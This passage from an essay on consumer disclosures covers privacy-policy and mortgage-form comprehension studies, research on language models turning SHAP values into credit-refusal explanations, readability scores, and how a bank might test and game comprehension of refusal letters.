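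Simplifying the privacy policy had little or no effect on how well people understood it, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. The policy was very unfavorable to participants, since it let the researchers sell their answers and give them to insurance companies. Even so, the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that people who saw the clear version were pleased with it, and that people who saw a blank screen were satisfied too.

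Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless. He and Chilton therefore circulated their paper before they collected the data, which makes the result more credible. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told the US Congress that simplification had "been tried for decades and failed". That is a broad conclusion to draw from research on privacy notices. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb takes its criticisms seriously but recommends testing which disclosures work instead of presuming that none do.

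People may also read a clear text closely and still miss what is new in it. The same University of Chicago Law School article describes an experiment in which 1,441 Americans read excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies on facial recognition and the scanning of emails. Some read older, vague wording, and others read newer, explicit wording. Both groups tended to think they had agreed to the practices. Lior Strahilevitz, one of the researchers, suggests that lay readers combine the text with what they already believe about companies.

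A more recent experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026), measured understanding with a quiz. The researchers asked 293 parents to decide whether a young child could use a learning website, and gave them six questions about its privacy policy. To pass, a parent had to answer at least five correctly without looking back at the policy.

| Version of the policy | Passed at the first attempt |
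|---|---|
| One page of plain text | 17.4% |
| The same, with key statements highlighted | 19.1% |
| Highlights and notes in simpler language | 20.8% |
| Highlights, in six sections of at least 5 seconds each | 30.6% |
| Highlights and simpler notes, in six timed sections | 14.5% |
| Plain text, then slides of at least 5 seconds each | 41.7% |

Adding simpler notes to the highlighted page raised the pass rate by less than two percentage points. In the timed version, parents with the notes did worse than parents without them. Parents who saw the slides did best, perhaps because the slides covered the key terms twice and made people slow down. But each group had only about 50 parents, and the only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed sections with notes. A few individual scores in the paper are impossible on a six-question quiz, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

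Parents who got the plain page spent a median of 10 seconds on it. When asked whether they had fully read and understood the policy, they said yes 82% of the time. In the groups where parents could accept the policy regardless of their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz accepted it.

### The American mortgage forms

Redesigning a disclosure can still work very well. American lenders used to give mortgage borrowers two overlapping federal forms after they applied and two more at closing. Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which later issued the circulars on credit models, to combine the forms. The bureau tested drafts on consumers in ten rounds, revising them as it went, and then proposed one form for each stage.

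Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) compares the new forms with the old ones. The study had 858 participants in 20 places across the United States. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the past five years, and the others planned to within two years. Each person received either the old or the new forms and answered questions about them in a supervised session of about an hour.

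| Questions | Right answers, old forms | Right answers, new forms |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 main questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |
| Comparing two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understanding the final form | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| Loan amount | 44.4% | 79.6% |
| Monthly payments | 46.1% | 70.9% |
| Interest rate | 81.9% | 86.6% |

These are gains in objective understanding, and they were about as large for people without recent mortgage experience as for those with it. They also held for complicated loans. But people answered one question about closing costs significantly better with the old forms, so the bureau worked out why, changed the new form and tested it again.

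### Why the forms worked better than the notices

Some of the contrast comes from the test conditions. The mortgage participants sat in a quiet room with the forms in front of them and little else to do. Kleimann Communication Group acknowledges that the results might not hold in a noisy, distracting place. But people with the old forms had the same quiet room, so the setting cannot explain the 17-point difference between the two groups.

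Borrowers also receive the first form while they can still choose another loan, because the lender must send it within three days of the application. Every lender has to use the same layout, so a borrower comparing two offers can find the monthly payment in the same place on both. The bureau also changed a label so that the total payment had the same name in two tables. Someone who receives a refusal letter has no second letter in the same format to compare it with, and the bank has already made its decision. She can still ask for a review, correct her file or apply elsewhere, but she has to know that she has these options.

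Another difference is that the answers to the mortgage questions were on the forms. A borrower who wants to know her monthly payment only has to find one number, but a bank's explanation may not contain what Ben wants to know, however plainly the bank words it.

The CFPB did not treat brevity as the goal. "If we reduced page count but increased confusion, we did the wrong thing", it wrote in *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers*. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), which advises British businesses, lists both simpler language and shorter terms under "techniques with mixed evidence".

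*The No-Reading Problem* (2014) proposes using people's limited attention more selectively. Sellers would find out what consumers expect a contract to contain, and could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they had put it in a standard warning box. Similarly, a lender could ask applicants what they think a credit model uses, then put any reason they would not expect in the most prominent place in the letter. An applicant who lost points because of her friends' debts would see that reason first. Ana's problem is harder because applicants generally expect missed payments to count, and only she would find them surprising.

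### Turning SHAP values into prose

Researchers now often use language models to put SHAP values into sentences. The values come from a separate scoring model, so anyone who has the values can check the sentences against them.

In two studies, people gave higher ratings when text accompanied the charts used to explain a model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 participants saw charts from several explanation methods, with and without text by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. Participants who knew least about explanation methods gained most. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) reports a much smaller study, in which five laypeople rated SHAP charts for a model that predicts liver disease. The average rating rose from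 1.55 out of 5 for the charts alone to 2.64 with a general text and 3.28 with a text adapted to the subject and the reader.

Neither study tested whether people could correctly answer a question about the model after reading the text. Truss and colleagues point out that their design could not measure this. Their analysis suggests that people's trust in the system increased largely because they felt they understood it.

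Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, looked for objective gains, but tested two language models instead of human readers. The models judged a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, they had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, SHAP values and general accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had a well-written explanation. Explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. In one task, the explanations seemed to make the models worse at noticing that a forecast was based on abnormal data.

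The explanations also made the models more confident, and a control test with uninformative text suggested that any text would have done so. In the forecast task, however, the explanation did not raise confidence significantly once the models had all the figures. Lukassen and colleagues chose electricity use because ordinary readers can reason about it from everyday knowledge, so the experiment is worth repeating with them.

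The clearest objective gains in understanding among human participants came from Xuan and colleagues' chatbot. The chatbot also pointed out what an explanation could not show, so its wording alone cannot account for the gains.

### Mistakes that the prose adds

A language model can get the numbers wrong when it turns them into sentences. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations for 100 refused applicants in a German credit dataset. Each model received the applicant's data, figures for accepted applicants and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The researchers then checked how often the text gave the right recorded value, the right direction (for or against the applicant) and the right order of importance:

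| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

If each letter includes three features, GPT-4.1's result for direction could mean errors in as many as 22 of every 100 letters. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure would be about six. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better, but a bank that sends millions of letters might prefer a small, cheap one.

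The errors are hard for a reader to notice. Across all four datasets, 86% of the mistakes about direction presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a drawback. An applicant who believed this might open an account to try to improve her chances.

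Some models invented a reason when the main features did not explain the prediction. In another dataset, the prediction was sometimes that a student would fail even though all three of the student's main features pointed towards passing. In such cases, two of the models wrote about past difficulties that the students had never had.

The mistakes also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini treated the checking account as the most important feature in every credit decision. This was true less often for women, so the model correctly named the most important feature for 65% of women and 90% of men. Hiding the applicants' sex would not prevent such an error, because the model was responding to their finances.

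Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft and compares them with the SHAP table. A second component then sends corrections to the writer. A bank could also avoid these errors by using fixed sentences with gaps for the data. Either method can make a letter match the SHAP table, but the table itself may be based on another person's missed payments.

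Prose of this kind has one advantage over a bare SHAP value: it usually includes the recorded data. But if the language model got Ana's number of missed payments wrong, she might complain about a mistake the bank had not made, or overlook one it had made.

### What a readability score measures

A bank that wants to show that its letters are clear could simply calculate a readability score. The best known, the Flesch reading ease score, dates from 1948 and comes with Microsoft Word. New York and Florida require insurance policies to reach a minimum score, as Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, note. The formula is:

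score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text, and only the length of the sentences and words affects it. Take two sentences that a bank might send to Ana:

- "Your score was too low this time."
- "The record shows that you missed payments in January and February on a credit card."

The first sentence has seven words of one syllable each and scores 115. The second has 15 words and 24 syllables, and scores 56. By this measure the first is far clearer, but it gives Ana nothing to check, and in the United States it would not count as a specific reason. If the bank changed "missed" to "made" in the second sentence, it would mean the opposite and still score 56.

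The formula also doesn't account for irrelevant material. Bucher and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 300 people, who had to accept or reject the privacy policies of imaginary apps. Each time, the researchers named five practices to avoid. Accepting a policy with no more than two of them improved a participant's chance of winning $8, and accepting one with more reduced it. Some policies were short and direct, while others were wordy and legalistic. Some also described ten irrelevant practices.

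People made the best choices with short policies that contained only relevant practices. The ten irrelevant practices worsened choices more than wordy language did, but they barely changed the Flesch readability score, because a long list of short sentences still scores well. Wordiness led people to accept more bad policies, while irrelevant practices led them to reject more good ones. If refusal letters work the same way, a wordy one might lead people to accept a wrong decision, though nobody in this experiment was judging a decision about themselves.

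### What the Consumer Duty asks firms to test

In guidance quoted by Bucher and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority tells firms how to test communications under Britain's Consumer Duty. Firms should check that customers can understand a communication well enough to make effective decisions and act in their own interests, and should consider which questions will measure understanding "in an objective way". Asking customers whether they found a letter clear would not measure it objectively, as the authority's own experiment on credit card refusals showed.

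If a firm tests messages to increase its sales, the authority also expects it to be able to test customers' understanding to "an equivalent standard". A large lender that compares versions of its loan advertisements would therefore find it harder to claim that it can't compare versions of a refusal letter.

The duty sets a goal for firms, but a lender still has to choose the questions for a comprehension test, the readers who take it and the pass mark. Bucher and colleagues argue that firms and regulators lack a rigorous way to measure clarity, and propose experiments like theirs to provide one. Applying their method to credit refusals would require deciding which response to a refusal letter is right. That is easy when the file contains a false entry, but much harder when the applicant disputes the lender's judgement.

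### A comprehension test for a refused loan

In a test of its refusal letters, a bank could give each reader a letter and the applicant's own papers, such as payslips and card statements. The reader would keep the letter throughout, as a real applicant would, and answer questions like these:

| Question | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|
| Which entries counted most against the applicant? | She knows where to look |
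| What did the bank record for each of them? | She can compare the record with her papers |
| Is any of this wrong? | She can find a mistake |
| Would €300 more in monthly income have been enough, or can you not tell from the letter? | She does not read too much into the explanation |
| What can she do if an entry is wrong, and by when? | She can act on it |

The third question matters most for contesting a decision. To test it fairly, the bank would put a false entry in some of the letters and leave the others correct. A simple score is h − f, where h is the share of readers who object to a letter with a false entry and f is the share who object to a correct one. A reader who objects to everything adds equally to both shares, so doing this doesn't raise the score. If 85% object to the faulty letters and 15% to the correct ones, the score is 0.70.

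The 80% pass mark that Ma and colleagues used sounds reasonable, but the new mortgage forms would have missed it, with an average of 76.2% after ten rounds of testing. An average can also hide a serious failure on a single question. In the parents' quiz, 78% got the easiest question right at the first attempt, but only 32% got the hardest right. A bank could therefore set a separate minimum for each essential question, perhaps 80% for finding the wrong entry and for knowing how to complain. It could also require a new letter to do better than both the old letter and a plain printout of the applicant's data.

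The pass mark should be used to judge whether the letter is clear enough, and no applicant should have to pass a quiz to ask for a review. Ma and colleagues gave parents in three of their groups two tries at the quiz and barred those who failed both times from accepting the policy. Only about 44% of these parents passed. A bank that set a similar requirement for reviews might shut out more than half of its applicants.

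A small test can mislead even an honest bank. If 80 out of 100 readers answer a question correctly, the true share among all similar readers could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. To be fairly sure that the true share exceeds 80%, a bank would need about 336 correct answers from 400 readers.

A less honest bank could pass in several ways. It could use yes-or-no questions, because someone guessing has an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six right, compared with about 0.5% when each question has four options. It could also recruit well-educated readers. In the parents' quiz, 32.1% of those with a graduate degree passed at the first attempt, compared with 11.8% of those who had stopped at high school. Or it could keep testing new panels until one passed. Suppose 75% of customers can answer a question, the pass mark is 80%, and each panel has 50 people. Each panel then has about a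 26% chance of passing, so a bank that tries five has a 78% chance that at least one will pass.

The easiest way for a bank to game a comprehension test is to write the questions after the letter. If the letter tells an applicant only that her score was too low, and the question is why the bank refused her, almost everyone will answer correctly. If the letter gave a false reason, readers who repeated it would also be marked correct. A regulator could prevent some of this by setting the questions in advance, choosing real letters at random and comparing the stated reasons with the bank's records. It would also need to see every result, including the failures. The consumer bureau published the question on which its new mortgage form did worse than the old one, but a bank would have less reason to publish bad results for its own letters.
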